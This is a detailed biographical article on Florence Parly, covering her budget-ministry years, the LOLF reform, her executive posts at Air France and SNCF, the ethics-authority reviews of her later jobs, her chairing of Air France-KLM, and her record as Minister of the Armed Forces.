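# Florence Parly: from budget official and company executive to Minister of the Armed Forces

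## How did a budget official become budget minister, and what did she do in the post?

Florence Parly (born 8 May 1963 in Boulogne-Billancourt, near Paris) is a French senior civil servant, company executive and former minister. She was Secretary of State for the Budget from January 2000 to May 2002 and Minister of the Armed Forces from 2017 to 2022, and she has chaired the board of the airline group Air France-KLM since June 2025. She worked at the finance ministry and then on the prime minister's staff before first joining a government, and she held no elected office when she did.

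### From the Budget Directorate to the government

Parly studied at Sciences Po, the Paris school of politics, and then at the École nationale d'administration (ENA), which trained France's senior civil servants until 2022. According to *Florence Parly*, a biographical note from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, she was in the ENA class named after the historian Fernand Braudel and joined the Budget Directorate after graduating. The directorate is the part of the finance ministry that prepares the state budget and negotiates spending with the other ministries.

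From 1991 to 1993 she was a junior adviser in the private offices (*cabinets*) of three ministries in turn: public service, housing and equipment, and the interior. A *cabinet* is a small team that a French minister picks personally, often from civil servants on leave from their usual posts, and its members leave when the minister does. After the Socialists lost power in 1993, Parly returned to the Budget Directorate, where she headed the office for social security, then the one for housing, equipment and urban planning (1994–1995), then the one for culture and broadcasting (1995–1997).

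The head of such an office reviews a ministry's spending requests, proposes a figure for each and negotiates it with that ministry's finance staff, but does not decide policy. Disputes they cannot settle go to the director, the ministers and finally the prime minister. There was a lot to review. The Socialist deputy Didier Migaud's *Rapport de M. Didier Migaud au nom de la commission spéciale* reproduces a hearing from early 2001 in which Parly put the number of budget chapters, the lines that restricted a manager's spending, at about 850. There had been nearly two thousand some ten years earlier.

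In 1997 the left won the parliamentary election, and the new prime minister, Lionel Jospin, appointed Parly as his budget adviser. She now worked in the office that received unsettled budget disputes.

*Femmes, énarques et professionnelles de la politique* (Achin and Lévêque, 2007) describes this as the administrative route into French politics, a "reversed" career in which an ENA graduate starts near the top of the state instead of in a town hall or a party branch. Few women took it. ENA graduates filled about 27 per cent of private office posts from the 1980s on, but women were barely 12 per cent of those graduates. Achin and Lévêque counted only eleven women from ENA who had reached the National Assembly or the government since 1945. Only two of them had entered government without sitting in the Assembly, as Parly did.

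Jospin appointed Parly Secretary of State for the Budget, a junior ministerial post, on 3 January 2000. She replaced Christian Sautter, who had become finance minister two months earlier when Dominique Strauss-Kahn resigned. In *Nomination de Mme Florence Parly au Secrétariat d'Etat au Budget*, Génisson (2000), writing for the official body that monitored equality between women and men in politics, welcomed the choice and called Parly's abilities "unanimously recognised". Parly prepared the budget and defended it in parliament, but she worked under the finance minister, who set the policy with Jospin. Sautter held that post until the end of March 2000, when Laurent Fabius, then president of the National Assembly, replaced him.

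### The surplus of 2000

Parly took office during a dispute over how to use unexpected tax revenue. Growth in 1999 had brought in more than the budget assumed, the government had been slow to admit it, and the opposition called the extra money a *cagnotte*, or kitty. In February 2000 Anne-Marie Idrac, a centrist deputy, asked for lower social charges and income tax. Parly replied that there was "no hidden treasure" but a good many fantasies, according to the Assemblée nationale's *politique fiscale* record of 9 February. She said the opposition had spent two and a half years accusing the government of overestimating growth and now complained that it was too cautious. The government would use the money as its multi-year plan set out, to reduce the deficit, fund priorities and cut taxes. The 2000 budget already contained 40 billion francs of tax cuts (about 6 billion euros), and more would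 follow if there was room.

By mid-March, the government had told the Assembly's finance committee that revenue in 2000 would exceed the forecast by 50 billion francs. Marc Laffineur, a deputy of the free-market party Démocratie libérale, put the true excess near 75 billion and accused the government of shifting 15 billion francs of 1999 revenue into 2000 to make the surplus look smaller. Parly answered that the committee had also arrived at 50 billion, according to the Assemblée nationale's *politique fiscale* record of 16 March.

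Migaud, a Socialist who led the committee's work on the budget, later confirmed the shift and explained it. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral des séances du mercredi 17 mai 2000* (2000) records his account, given in the debate on the spring supplementary budget (a law that changes the current year's budget after parliament has voted it). The committee had got its figures from the Treasury's central accounting office. It counted 25 billion francs because 1999 had ended on a higher base than forecast, 11 billion because growth in 2000 looked stronger, and about 15 billion, the sum Laffineur had cited, in non-tax revenue that belonged to 1999 but that the state had booked or collected late. Migaud described this as "assuredly excessive" caution, not as a trick.

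Parly opened that debate on 17 May. She had 51 billion francs to allocate, and proposed about 40 billion in tax cuts and about 10 billion in spending.

| Main uses of the money, spring 2000 | Billion francs |
|---|---|
| Standard rate of VAT, from 20.6 to 19.6 per cent | 18.5 |
| One point off the two lowest rates of income tax | 11 |
| Housing tax (a local tax on occupiers) | 11 |
| Repairs and aid after the December 1999 storms, a Caribbean cyclone and the *Erika* oil spill | over 6 |
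| Hospitals | 2.6 |
| Schools | 1 |
| Poor urban districts | 0.45 |

The income tax cut took more than 650,000 households out of the tax. The housing tax measure merged separate reliefs into one scheme tied to income, which freed 1.3 million taxpayers from the tax. It also abolished the share that went to the regions, which the state would pay a grant instead. When Parly said that this preserved the regions' autonomy, opposition deputies laughed, and they heckled her throughout. After one deputy compared her speech to a county councillor's, Philippe Auberger, of the Gaullist party RPR, called out that she would first have to get elected.

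The more serious complaint concerned the deficit. Parly insisted that the government was not sacrificing deficit reduction. She said deficits had fallen by 90 billion francs between 1997 and 1999, compared with 20 billion between 1993 and 1996. Because the government had achieved two years' worth of reduction in 1999, she argued, it could cut taxes in 2000 before resuming deficit reductions of about 20 billion a year in 2001. Gilles Carrez, another RPR deputy, called the reduction "virtual".

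The end-of-year figures support Carrez's claim about 2000, at least in part. Tax revenue kept rising, and Parly herself reported more than 75 billion francs of extra tax revenue, according to the Assemblée nationale's *politique fiscale* record of 14 December. She also claimed 100 billion francs of tax cuts for the year, though the items she listed come to 90 billion. Laffineur's number had turned out about right, but this does not prove that the ministry knew it in March. According to *Les budgets de l’État et de la Sécurité sociale en 2001*, an analysis by the OFCE, an economic research institute at Sciences Po, tax revenue would have exceeded the original forecast by 92 billion francs without the cuts made during the year. Of this, 67 billion went to lower taxes and social contributions, 7 billion went to extra spending, and 18 billion made up for non-tax revenue that the government chose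 not to collect. The deficit was 209.5 billion francs, only 6 billion less than planned, and that reduction came from a smaller payment to the European Union and a better balance on the Treasury's special accounts. The finance committee of the Assemblée nationale called the improvement modest.

### The tax plan and the 2001 budget

On 31 August 2000 Fabius presented a three-year plan of tax cuts, which Dupont, Sterdyniak and Touzé, in *Impôts*, put at 120 billion francs. Banque magazine (2000) listed the measures. Every income tax rate would fall, the top one from 54 per cent to 52.5 per cent by 2003. A 10 per cent surcharge on company tax would be phased out over three years, bringing the rate to 33.33 per cent, and small firms would pay 15 per cent on their first 250,000 francs of profit from 2002. Private motorists would no longer have to buy an annual tax disc. A smaller tax credit on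 dividends and slower depreciation would offset part of the cuts for companies.

The income tax cuts were larger for the lower tax brackets, with the lowest rate falling from 9.5 to 7 per cent. The plan also cut the duty on heating oil by about 30 per cent. After the protests of September 2000 over fuel prices, the government gave hauliers a larger rebate on diesel. The OFCE economists judged that the fuel measures contradicted the government's environmental aims.

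The 2001 budget, the first that Parly prepared from the start, set spending at 1,705 billion francs (260 billion euros) and the deficit at 186 billion, down from the 215 billion first planned for 2000. New tax measures reduced revenue by 47 billion francs. Spending was to rise by 0.3 per cent after inflation, with 11,337 new civilian posts, more than half of them in education. The OFCE questioned how tight the budget was. The government had moved the cost of some cuts in employers' contributions into a separate fund, which lowered recorded spending by 8 billion francs without saving anything. Including the capital that the state was putting into public companies raised spending growth to 0.9 per cent. The government limited spending by holding down investment. Civilian capital spending fell by 3.5 per cent, and money for military equipment, at the ministry Parly would run from 2017, stayed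 below its 1999 level.

### The LOLF

The longest-lasting reform of these years, the organic law of 1 August 2001 (LOLF), began as a bill from parliament, not the government. It rewrote the rules for preparing, voting and checking the state budget, replacing an ordinance of January 1959 that deputies and senators had tried 36 times to reform. Migaud wrote the bill, having launched the work with Fabius while Fabius still presided over the Assembly. Alain Lambert, who would succeed Parly as budget minister, steered it through the Senate, and Parly spoke for the government.

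At the hearing that Migaud printed, she explained the change using the example of the prefectures, the state's local offices, which cost about 7 billion francs a year. Under the 1959 rules, parliament funded them through six chapters: four for staff, one for running costs, and one for buildings, shared with the police, civil security and the ministry's headquarters. Nobody could see directly from the budget what the prefectures cost, or hold one person to account for them. Under the new rules, they would form a single programme with a named manager, ranked tasks and indicators of results. The manager could move money between running costs, investment and the rest, but could not use money meant for other things to pay for jobs. A year later, the government would have to show parliament the results alongside the targets.

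Parly thought all this depended on having broad programmes, about 150 of them in place of the 850 chapters. She warned against dividing them again into small allocations to preserve the "comfortable illusion" of control in advance, which she said her own ministry also enjoyed. The reform would loosen the finance ministry's control over other ministries and change the work of the Budget Directorate, where she had spent the 1990s doing such advance checks.

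Migaud agreed with the aim but was "almost shocked" to hear her put parliament's vote and the ministry's prior control side by side, since parliament authorises spending and the ministry checks it. He did not want to vote on 847 items, but he also rejected the budget's existing broad groupings as the new unit, because a vote on blocks that large would mean little. His committee's text put the programmes inside larger missions and added a ceiling on the number of state jobs in each ministry. Parly did not contest the difficulty and asked for worked examples and trials.

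Civil service unions raised a different objection. The FSU, a federation strong among teachers, wanted to keep the chapters because pooled budgets in education had already led local managers to replace permanent staff with contract workers. Jean-Louis Butour of the CGT pointed to Britain, where 77 per cent of civil servants worked in agencies run on targets. He predicted that simplified objectives would produce simplified results, with managers at each level making small and then large "arrangements with reality". Parly did not address this objection in making her case, and assumed that the indicators would measure what mattered.

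The Assembly passed the bill at second reading on 21 June 2001. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral, 2e séance du jeudi 21 juin 2001* (2001) shows Parly giving the government's opinion on one amendment after another, most of them Migaud's. The Socialists and the three main opposition groups voted in favour. The Communists abstained, as they had at first reading. Their speaker, Jacques Brunhes, argued that the executive still dominated the budget debate and that control of accounts must not come before social needs. Henri Emmanuelli, the Socialist chairman of the finance committee, partly agreed with his first point. He said the reformers had left alone Article 40 of the constitution, which stops deputies from proposing higher spending, because the president had ruled out further constitutional change.

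In closing, Parly said she was "very proud" to have had a part in work that belonged to the deputies, and that the government's role had been to "enlighten and facilitate". Migaud replied that the vote would not have come without her close attention and Fabius's. Speakers are generous at the end of such a debate, but the two accounts are consistent, and they describe her as a helpful counterpart to the law's authors rather than one of them. The state first applied the new rules in full to the 2006 budget, long after she had left.

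### The 2002 budget and the end of the post

The left lost the presidential and parliamentary elections of spring 2002, and Parly left office on 6 May. In July the new finance minister, Francis Mer, introduced a supplementary budget whose first aim, he said, was to make the 2002 budget honest again. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral des séances du jeudi 18 juillet 2002* (2002) records his argument that the previous government had built the budget on growth of 2.5 per cent. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, he said, it conceded that growth might be a little over 2.2 per cent, while international organisations and the main forecasting institutes already expected much less. He said growth was heading for 1.4 or 1.5 per cent, and he raised the planned deficit from 30.4 to 43.5 billion euros. At the next sitting, a speaker for the new majority said that the 2001 deficit had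 also overshot, from 28 to 32 billion euros, with another 1.8 billion in unpaid bills "swept under the carpet" (Assemblée nationale, 2002).

Parly no longer had a seat from which to reply, so her former allies replied for her. When Mer claimed that the state could not have met its commitments for 2002 without new money, Migaud shouted "That's false!" and told Mer he was doing worse. Augustin Bonrepaux, another Socialist, objected that Mer complained about the balance but was not restoring it. Migaud and Bonrepaux then each defended a motion to throw out the bill, and the Assembly rejected both.

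By Mer's own figures, the extra 13 billion euros consisted of 6.7 billion in lost revenue and 6.3 billion in additional spending, so the growth forecast explains at most about half. The income tax cut he proposed in the same bill added another 2.55 billion. He had also chosen the most pessimistic end of the auditors' range for tax revenue, which was understandable while his government could still blame the previous one. He admitted that ministries always put off paying some bills until the following year, but objected to the scale. The growth forecast is harder to defend, because outside forecasters had warned about it in the autumn, when there was still time to change the budget, and the government had kept to it. Parly's share of the responsibility is less clear, since the growth assumption was also a decision for Fabius and Jospin. But she had defended the budget in parliament, and her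 ministry had forecast far too little revenue for 2000 and far too much for 2002.

In June 2002 she had stood for the National Assembly as a Socialist in the first constituency of the Yonne, in Burgundy, and lost in the second round to Jean-Pierre Soisson, a former minister. Most women who took the administrative route into politics had done better the first time they stood. Achin and Lévêque studied nine such women, all ENA graduates who eventually reached the Assembly, and only two had lost their first race.

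Parly went back to the civil service. In 2003 and 2004 she worked at Agence France Trésor, the office that borrows for the state and manages its debt, and she then chaired the board of the regional development agency of Île-de-France, the region around Paris, until 2006. From 2004 to 2006 she was also a regional councillor in Burgundy and a vice-president of the council under the Socialist François Patriat. In 2006 she left the council and joined Air France. According to Achin and Lévêque's figures, a quarter of the men who had attended ENA worked for a company at some point in their careers, compared with barely a tenth of the women.

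## What did she run at Air France and SNCF, and what does she do now?

Parly worked at Air France for eight years and at SNCF, the state railway, for nearly three. She ran large divisions at both but headed neither company. She now chairs the board of Air France-KLM, the airline's parent group, while a chief executive manages the group.

### Cargo, short-haul flights and trains

She was director of investment strategy at Air France from 2006 to 2008. She was then deputy chief executive in charge of cargo from 2008 to 2012 and of short-haul operations in 2013, according to Air France-KLM's *Information about the Board Directors whose re-appointment is proposed* (2026), a notice to shareholders. She moved to SNCF in 2014 as a deputy chief executive and ran SNCF Voyageurs, its passenger business, from 2016 until June 2017.

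Accounts of the cargo post differ. Journal de l'Aviation dates it from 2009 to 2013 and makes her deputy head of the cargo division. Jolt Capital (2023), an investment firm that she later joined as an adviser, agrees with the airline group, though both accounts may come from Parly herself. The starting date matters because world trade collapsed in the last months of 2008, during the financial crisis, and air freight fell with it. If she took over in 2008, she had to respond to the slump as it began, whereas by 2009 she would have inherited a business already in trouble.

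Whichever date is used, she did not cause the slump, and she controlled only part of the response. Air France carried freight in both cargo aircraft and the holds of passenger aircraft, so some of the space she had to sell depended on passenger timetables that others set.

The short-haul post covered Orly, the second Paris airport, and the airline's operations at other airports in France. The airline's short-haul routes were losing passengers to low-cost airlines and high-speed trains. Parly took the post in the second year of Transform 2015, Air France-KLM's restructuring plan to reduce its costs and debt. A year later she joined SNCF, which ran the high-speed trains. SNCF Voyageurs also ran regional trains, and the regional councils paid for them and set the level of service.

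The company biographies list these posts but don't attribute any particular decision or result to her. She held none of them for more than about four years, and the heads of the two groups made the final decisions on fleets, jobs and investment. The posts show that two large companies trusted her with big operations, but are weak evidence of how well she ran those operations.

### The payment from Air France

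Parly left Air France in 2014. The press reported at the time that she was moving on to other activities. The terms of her departure became public only in 2017, when as a new minister she had to declare her past income to the High Authority for Transparency in Public Life (HATVP). According to Mauduit's article for the investigative site Mediapart, *Mystery of French minister's massive Air France pay-off*, her declaration indicated that Air France had dismissed her and that she had received 407,231 euros net.

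Mauduit objected to the system as much as to the sum. Parly was a career civil servant, and senior officials like her could take well-paid company jobs while keeping their security of employment. The French state was the largest shareholder in the airline that paid her. Severance is supposed to compensate someone for losing a job, and Parly still had a career in the state to return to. But French law entitles dismissed employees to compensation even if other work is open to them, so the criticism applies to whatever she negotiated beyond what Air France already owed her.

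### Boards and the Thales seat

When she became minister in June 2017, Parly sat on the boards of Altran, an engineering consultancy, Ingenico, which made payment terminals, and Zodiac Aerospace, which made aircraft equipment. She resigned from all three. She had been a director of the airline caterer Servair until 2014 and of the public investment bank until 2015.

Her husband, Martin Vial, had a more direct conflict of interest. He headed the agency that manages the French state's shareholdings and sat on the board of Thales, one of the main suppliers to Parly's ministry. Within a week of her appointment, he asked the state to replace him on that board.

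### What a former minister may do

Parly left the government on 20 May 2022. For the next three years, a 2013 law required her to consult the HATVP before taking any paid work in a company. The authority considers two risks, one criminal and one ethical.

Article 432-13 of the penal code makes it an offence for a former minister to work for, advise or invest in a private company if, in the previous three years, she supervised it, made or advised on a contract with it, or proposed or advised on official decisions about its operations. The ban also covers any company that shares at least 30 per cent of its capital with the first or has an exclusive contract with it. The maximum penalty is three years in prison and a fine of 200,000 euros. Only what the minister actually did counts, so a contract between her ministry and a company does not by itself bar her from joining it.

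To assess the wider ethical risk, the authority asks whether the new job casts doubt on the minister's conduct in office and whether it could compromise the independence and impartiality of the administration she used to direct.

Parly first applied in September 2022, for a consulting firm that would advise companies and local authorities on strategy and organisation. She ruled out consulting in the defence sector or working for her old ministry. HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-392 du 18 octobre 2022* (2022) approved the plan, but barred her from taking on any company as a client if she had performed an act listed in Article 432-13 in relation to it. Didier Migaud, her old counterpart on the LOLF, signed this opinion and those that followed as president of the HATVP, which makes its decisions collectively.

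In twelve months the authority gave seven opinions on her plans and refused none of them.

| Opinion | Proposed work | Ministry's dealings with the company | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Her own consulting firm | None, as the firm did not yet exist | Approved with limits |
| 7 March 2023 | Supervisory commission of the Caisse des Dépôts, a public financial institution | A 200 million euro defence fund | Approved without limits |
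| 21 March 2023 | Boards of Newcleo (nuclear power) and Ipsos (polling), and advice to CEO2CEO Consulting | None by Parly, on her word | Approved with limits |
| 11 April 2023 | Board of Air France-KLM | Two contracts for maintaining military aircraft | Approved with limits |
| 25 July 2023 | Boards of the bank CIC in Switzerland and Luxembourg | None by Parly, on her word | Approved with limits |
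| 25 July 2023 | Board of Eutelsat (satellites) | A contract for satellite communications | Approved with limits |
| October 2023 | Board of Verkor (batteries) | None by Parly, on her word | Approved with limits |

Until 20 May 2025, the limits barred Parly from approaching or lobbying the departments she had directed. They also barred her from contacting ministers who had served alongside her and her former advisers while they held public posts, for three years after she stopped working with each of them.

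In two of the cases, the authority looked at who had signed the ministry's contracts. The head of purchasing at the defence procurement agency had signed those with Air France under delegated powers, and HATVP's *Délibération n° 2023-107 du 11 avril 2023* (2023) found that Parly had played no actual part. A subdirector in the ministry's network and IT directorate signed the Eutelsat contract after she had left, but tendering takes months and had probably begun while she was minister. HATVP's *Délibération n° 2023-183 du 25 juillet 2023* (2023) cites her statement that neither she nor her advisers had intervened in the tendering.

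For several other companies, her statement was the main evidence. HATVP's *Délibération n° 2023-182 du 25 juillet 2023* (2023), on the two CIC banks, rules out the criminal risk based on her statement and "the information available". Each time it ruled out this risk, the authority noted that a criminal court could decide otherwise. Its approval therefore rests on a check of the file a former minister presents, which gives less assurance than an investigation would.

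The Caisse des Dépôts is the only case in which Parly had personally signed something. In December 2020 she and the head of Bpifrance, the public investment bank, signed a letter of intent to create a fund for companies with technology useful to defence. A Bpifrance subsidiary managed the fund, and the Caisse owned half of Bpifrance, well above the 30 per cent threshold in the penal code. HATVP's *Délibération n° 2023-78 du 7 mars 2023* (2023) held that the risk was too small to prevent her appointment because both bodies were public and served the general interest. It also found no ethical risk because the president of the National Assembly was appointing her to a body under parliament's supervision. This is a reasonable reading of a rule meant to stop ministers from favouring a future private employer, but it placed no limits on her in the case where she was most clearly involved.

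The law also has a gap, because it covers only paid work. Parly planned to join the advisory committee of Exotrail, a French space company, and two councils of the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a research institute in London. Since neither would pay her, *Délibération n° 2023-99 du 21 mars 2023* (2023) declared the roles outside HATVP's control. An unpaid former defence minister can be as useful to a space company as a paid one might be to a polling firm, but only the polling firm's offer needed approval.

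### Her other posts since 2022

HATVP's *Délibération n° 2023-224 du 10 octobre 2023* (2023) cleared Parly to represent an investment fund owned by seven insurers on Verkor's board, but she may never have taken the seat, since Air France-KLM does not list it among her current or recent posts. She left the Caisse des Dépôts in February 2024. In May 2025, just before she became chair of Air France-KLM, she gave up her seats at Ipsos, Newcleo and CIC's Swiss bank.

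She has been a director of Eutelsat since July 2023 and of Pierre Fabre, a pharmaceutical and cosmetics company, since November 2023. She has also chaired the board of the Conservatoire national des arts et métiers (Cnam), a public institution that teaches mainly working adults, since May 2023. She is a trustee of the IISS and has chaired its advisory council since November 2025.

Her work for Jolt Capital, which invests in advanced technology companies, comes closest to the field she had promised to avoid as a consultant. The firm took her on as a senior adviser in July 2023 and welcomed her experience, gained at the ministry, of financing "complex, dual-use technology", which has both civil and military uses. The post did not plainly breach her undertaking to the HATVP, because that had concerned her own consulting firm. She became an operating partner in March 2026, ten months after the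 restrictions on contacting her old departments had ended.

### Chair of Air France-KLM

Parly became a director of Air France-KLM in December 2023, and the board chose her as its next chair on 29 April 2025. She took over on 4 June from Anne-Marie Couderc, whose term had ended. The group classes her as an independent director. Under the French corporate governance code, directors normally don't qualify as independent if the company has employed them in the previous five years, and Parly had left Air France nine years before joining the board.

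Under French company law, the chief executive runs the company and acts in its name, while the chair organises the work of the board. The board sets the strategy, appoints the chief executive and can remove him. At Air France-KLM, Benjamin Smith has been chief executive since 2018. Parly can influence what the board discusses and whom it appoints, especially because she chairs its nomination and governance committee, but she does not manage the airlines. The board had 19 members in early 2026, including Anne-Marie Idrac, who as a deputy had pressed Parly for tax cuts in 2000.

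Their pay reflects this division. As chair, Parly receives a fixed 350,000 euros a year, with no bonus, shares or severance, according to Air France-KLM's *Rémunération des mandataires sociaux* (2026). Smith receives a salary, a long-term incentive and an annual bonus worth up to 150 per cent of his salary if he meets his targets, or 180 per cent if he exceeds them. In June 2025, shareholders approved his pay for 2024 with 79.9 per cent of the vote. The board's remuneration committee attributed most of the opposition to one large shareholder that consistently objects on principle.

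Air France-KLM did well in 2025, the year she took over as chair. Revenue rose by 4.9 per cent to 33 billion euros, and the operating result rose by 403 million to 2 billion, passing that mark for the first time. Cheaper fuel contributed a lot to this, adding 394 million euros according to the group's *Full Year 2025* (2026), while higher unit costs more than cancelled out the gain in unit revenue. Parly chaired the board for under seven months of the year, so little of the improvement can be credited to her. Nor does she bear much responsibility for the group's failure to meet a target, set in 2023, of cutting the greenhouse gas intensity of its flights by 10 per cent between 2019 and 2025.

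As chair, Parly decides on senior appointments with the other directors. On 2 February 2026 the board gave Marjan Rintel a second four-year term as head of KLM, the group's Dutch airline, whose costs and operations needed improvement. According to Air France-KLM (2026), Parly praised "promising results" but added that "much remains to be done". Smith oversees Rintel's work.

Parly's term as a director ran out at the shareholders' meeting of 3 June 2026. The company proposed to renew it, and she was still chair in December. On 3 December the board voted unanimously to keep Benjamin Smith as chief executive for four more years. According to Air France-KLM's *Renouvellement du mandat de Benjamin Smith en tant que Directeur général* (2026), Parly said Smith had the board's full confidence and its support for the large projects ahead.

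The largest of these is the takeover of the Scandinavian airline SAS. A month after Parly became chair, the group announced that it would raise its stake from 19.9 to 60.5 per cent, with the Danish state keeping 26.4 per cent. The group had hoped to complete the purchase in the second half of 2026, but in early December it was still waiting for the European Commission's approval.

The group also announced on 3 December that it would become Aravel Group, a play on "art of travel" and the Caravelle, Air France's 1950s jet airliner. The airlines will keep their own names, according to Journal du Net's *Air France-KLM devient Aravel Group* (2026). Air France-KLM says shareholders are due to vote on the legal name change on 14 April 2027.

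## What did she change as Minister of the Armed Forces?

Parly became Minister of the Armed Forces on 21 June 2017, the day after Sylvie Goulard unexpectedly resigned. Goulard had held the post for five weeks, and prosecutors were looking into claims that her party, the centrist MoDem, had misused European Parliament money to pay fictitious assistants. Defense News reported that four senior ministers left within a couple of days. President Emmanuel Macron replaced Goulard with Parly, an SNCF executive who had never worked in the ministry. Parly served for nearly five years, under Prime Minister Édouard Philippe until July 2020 and then under Jean Castex until 20 May 2022.

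### Who decides what

A French defence minister prepares and carries out defence policy but does not decide whether the country goes to war. Chemins de mémoire's *La subordination du militaire au politique* (2023) describes the division of powers. The president is head of the armed forces, chairs the defence council and can order a nuclear strike, and in practice troops go on armed missions abroad only if he decides to send them. The prime minister is responsible for national defence as a whole. The chief of the defence staff, the country's most senior officer, commands operations and is subordinate to the minister.

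The minister's duties are mostly managerial. She must see that the forces have the equipment, training and upkeep they need, and she runs their organisation, staff, buildings and industrial policy, according to a government reply in the Assemblée nationale's *Question N° 236* (2012). She only "contributes" to policy on arms exports, which an office under the prime minister controls on his behalf, according to its head's hearing at the Assemblée nationale. Parly is therefore best judged by how the ministry spent its money and treated its staff. She had less influence over the size of the budget, and least over the conduct of operations.

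### The budget cut of July 2017

On 6 July 2017, in her first hearing before the Assembly's defence committee, Parly described the armed forces as working beyond their means. They were 30 per cent busier than planned, their tanker aircraft were 51 years old on average, and 60 per cent of armoured vehicles lacked the necessary protection. She repeated Macron's promise to raise defence spending from 1.7 to 2 per cent of GDP by 2025. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 2* (2017) shows that she took the 2 per cent target to mean 50 billion euros, excluding pensions and overseas operations. She also warned that "adjustments" to the current year's budget were coming very soon, but gave no figure.

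Five days later the government announced an 850 million euro cut to the defence budget, about a fifth of the savings it wanted from the state that year. General Pierre de Villiers, chief of the defence staff since 2014, attacked the cut before the same committee behind closed doors, and his remarks leaked. Macron told the military leadership that he was "the boss". De Villiers resigned on 19 July, saying he could no longer guarantee the armed forces he believed France needed, according to DW's *France's army chief resigns over Macron's budget cuts* (2017). The German Marshall Fund's *French Chief of Defense's Resignation a Difficult Start for Macron* called it a deep crisis of confidence between the political leadership and the military. Macron replaced de Villiers with General François Lecointre.

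Parly was a minor figure in this quarrel. She had been in office for less than a month, and her ministry attributed the decision to the prime minister in a written reply to a deputy (Assemblée nationale, *Réduction des dépenses militaires et engagement des forces armées*). She had to absorb the cut, all of which came out of equipment. The ministry covered about half of it by withholding payments to international organisations and deferred the other 420 million to 2018. Parly postponed the renovation of 45 Mirage 2000D fighters and the order for a fifth Barracuda nuclear attack submarine, but the ministry cancelled no programme.

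She also had to recover money that the government had frozen, 2.7 billion euros in mid-2017. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 100* (2018), she told the finance committee in June 2018 that the last 700 million had arrived at the very end of the year and that the ministry had spent it in 48 hours. Spending in 2017 was 800 million euros higher than in 2016, according to the same record. Olivier Gaillard, who examined the defence budget for the committee, credited her "tenacity" and better tax revenue in the last months. He belonged to Macron's party and so had reason to praise her, but he also complained that the ministry had carried 3.15 billion euros of unpaid bills into 2018. Parly had been on the other side of such negotiations at the Budget Directorate from 1993 to 1997, which probably helped.

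### The military programming law for 2019–2025

A military programming law sets out planned defence spending over several years, but parliament must still approve the money each year. Parly's law, dated 13 July 2018, was meant to end a quarter-century of decline. The Sénat backed it by 326 votes to 14. The fullest assessment is *La loi de programmation militaire (LPM) 2019-2025 et les capacités des armées* (2022), an audit by the Cour des comptes, the independent body that checks the state's accounts.

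| Year | Planned (billion euros, without pensions) | Voted | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 35.9 | 35.9 | 35.85 |
| 2020 | 37.6 | 37.51 | 37.49 |
| 2021 | 39.3 | 39.21 | |
| 2022 | 41.0 | 40.9 | |
| 2023 | 44.0 | | |
| 2024 | 47 (ministry's goal, not in the law) | | |
| 2025 | 50 (ministry's goal, not in the law) | | |

The auditors finished their work in January 2022, so their annual spending figures stop at 2020. A year later, *Rapport d'information sur le bilan de la loi de programmation militaire 2019-2025* (Gassilloud, Chenevard and Jacobelli, 2023) reviewed the first four years for the Assembly and found that the ministry had kept to the financial plan. Jacobelli belonged to the far-right opposition.

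This was unusual, because under each of the programming laws for 2003–2008 and 2009–2014, the ministry had fallen short of its planned investment by nearly a year's worth. It had counted on money from selling property and radio frequencies that never came in, set aside too little for overseas operations, and then cut equipment to pay for them. It had also renegotiated firm orders, at great cost. In 2003 it ordered 17 frigates of one type. By 2014 it had cut the order to eight, which will cost as much as the original 17.

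Parly's law relied almost entirely on ordinary budget money and raised the yearly provision for overseas operations from 450 million euros to 1.1 billion. In its first two years, spending on equipment slightly exceeded the plan. She could not have done this without Macron's promise to spend 2 per cent of GDP on defence. But her ministry based the law on realistic assumptions and carried it out steadily, and this was the strongest result of her time there. When she was budget minister, by contrast, the finance ministry's revenue forecasts were sometimes far too high and sometimes far too low.

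The plan left most of the growth until after 2022, when Macron's first term ended. Funding was to rise by 1.7 billion euros a year until 2022 and then by 3 billion a year. Of the 15.8 billion euros to be added to the 2018 budget of 34.2 billion, 9 billion would come after 2022, as would 4,500 of the 6,000 new posts. The law fixed amounts only up to 2023, for a total of 197.8 billion euros. The ministry's goals for the last two years would bring the total to about 295 billion.

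Article 7 of the law required an update in 2021, which should have settled the funding for 2024 and 2025. The government decided it did not need a new law and instead held a debate and a vote on a statement in June 2021. Parly adjusted priorities within the existing budget. Tanguy's *French defence minister details budget strategy* reports that she told deputies in May that she wanted permanent defences against drones at a dozen sites, underwater drones to protect communication cables, and 1,300 encryption devices for tactical radios. But the money for 2024 and 2025 still had no legal basis when she left. Parliament passed a larger programming law in 2023, and the defence budget reached 50 billion euros in 2025, though inflation had by then reduced what that sum could buy.

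The auditors also worried that the ministry was signing orders much faster than it paid for them. The main text of their report put the unpaid commitments at 54 billion euros at the end of 2021. After reviewing that year's accounts, they added a preface that raised the figure to 83 billion, and they expected it to reach nearly 100 billion by the end of 2025. Large commitments are normal when a submarine takes a decade to build, but they leave later ministers fewer choices. Training and the availability of equipment remained below target, and the forces could not yet sustain a high-intensity war. Gassilloud and colleagues counted 25 of the 52 types of equipment listed in the law's annex as running late by early 2023. The Cour des comptes did not treat the gaps as a failure to carry out the law, since the plan had always needed a second stage up to 2030.

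### Reforms inside the ministry

Aircraft maintenance was the reform most within her own powers. When she arrived, fewer than half of the forces' aircraft could fly. Several firms often maintained a single type under separate contracts, so no single firm was responsible for keeping it able to fly. Parly reorganised the directorate in charge and had it negotiate a few broad contracts in place of about twenty, each making a manufacturer responsible for a result. The first covered four helicopter fleets and two aeroplane fleets. She had chosen to replace most equipment one for one instead of enlarging the fleets, so the plan depended on keeping existing aircraft able to fly. In 2022, however, the Cour des comptes found availability below target despite heavy spending, and a year later Gassilloud and colleagues called the results uncertain.

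In September 2018 Parly set up the Defence Innovation Agency, which brought together research and innovation schemes that different parts of the ministry had run separately. It could finance a small company's prototype, support university research or adapt civilian technology for military use. Parly had promised in 2017 to raise the yearly defence research budget from 730 million euros to 1 billion, and the ministry reached that figure. The agency's tools later included the 200 million euro investment fund for which she signed a letter of intent in 2020. The deputies wanted the agency to have more staff.

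The space command was President Macron's initiative, which he announced in July 2019. Parly presented the strategy behind it twelve days later. France would watch other countries' satellites more closely and develop ways to defend its own, such as small patrol satellites and lasers that could dazzle an attacker. The command opened in Toulouse that September within the air force, which became the Air and Space Force a year later. Parly's contribution was to fund the strategy, which the programming law had not covered. Her ministry got no extra budget for it and delayed other spending instead.

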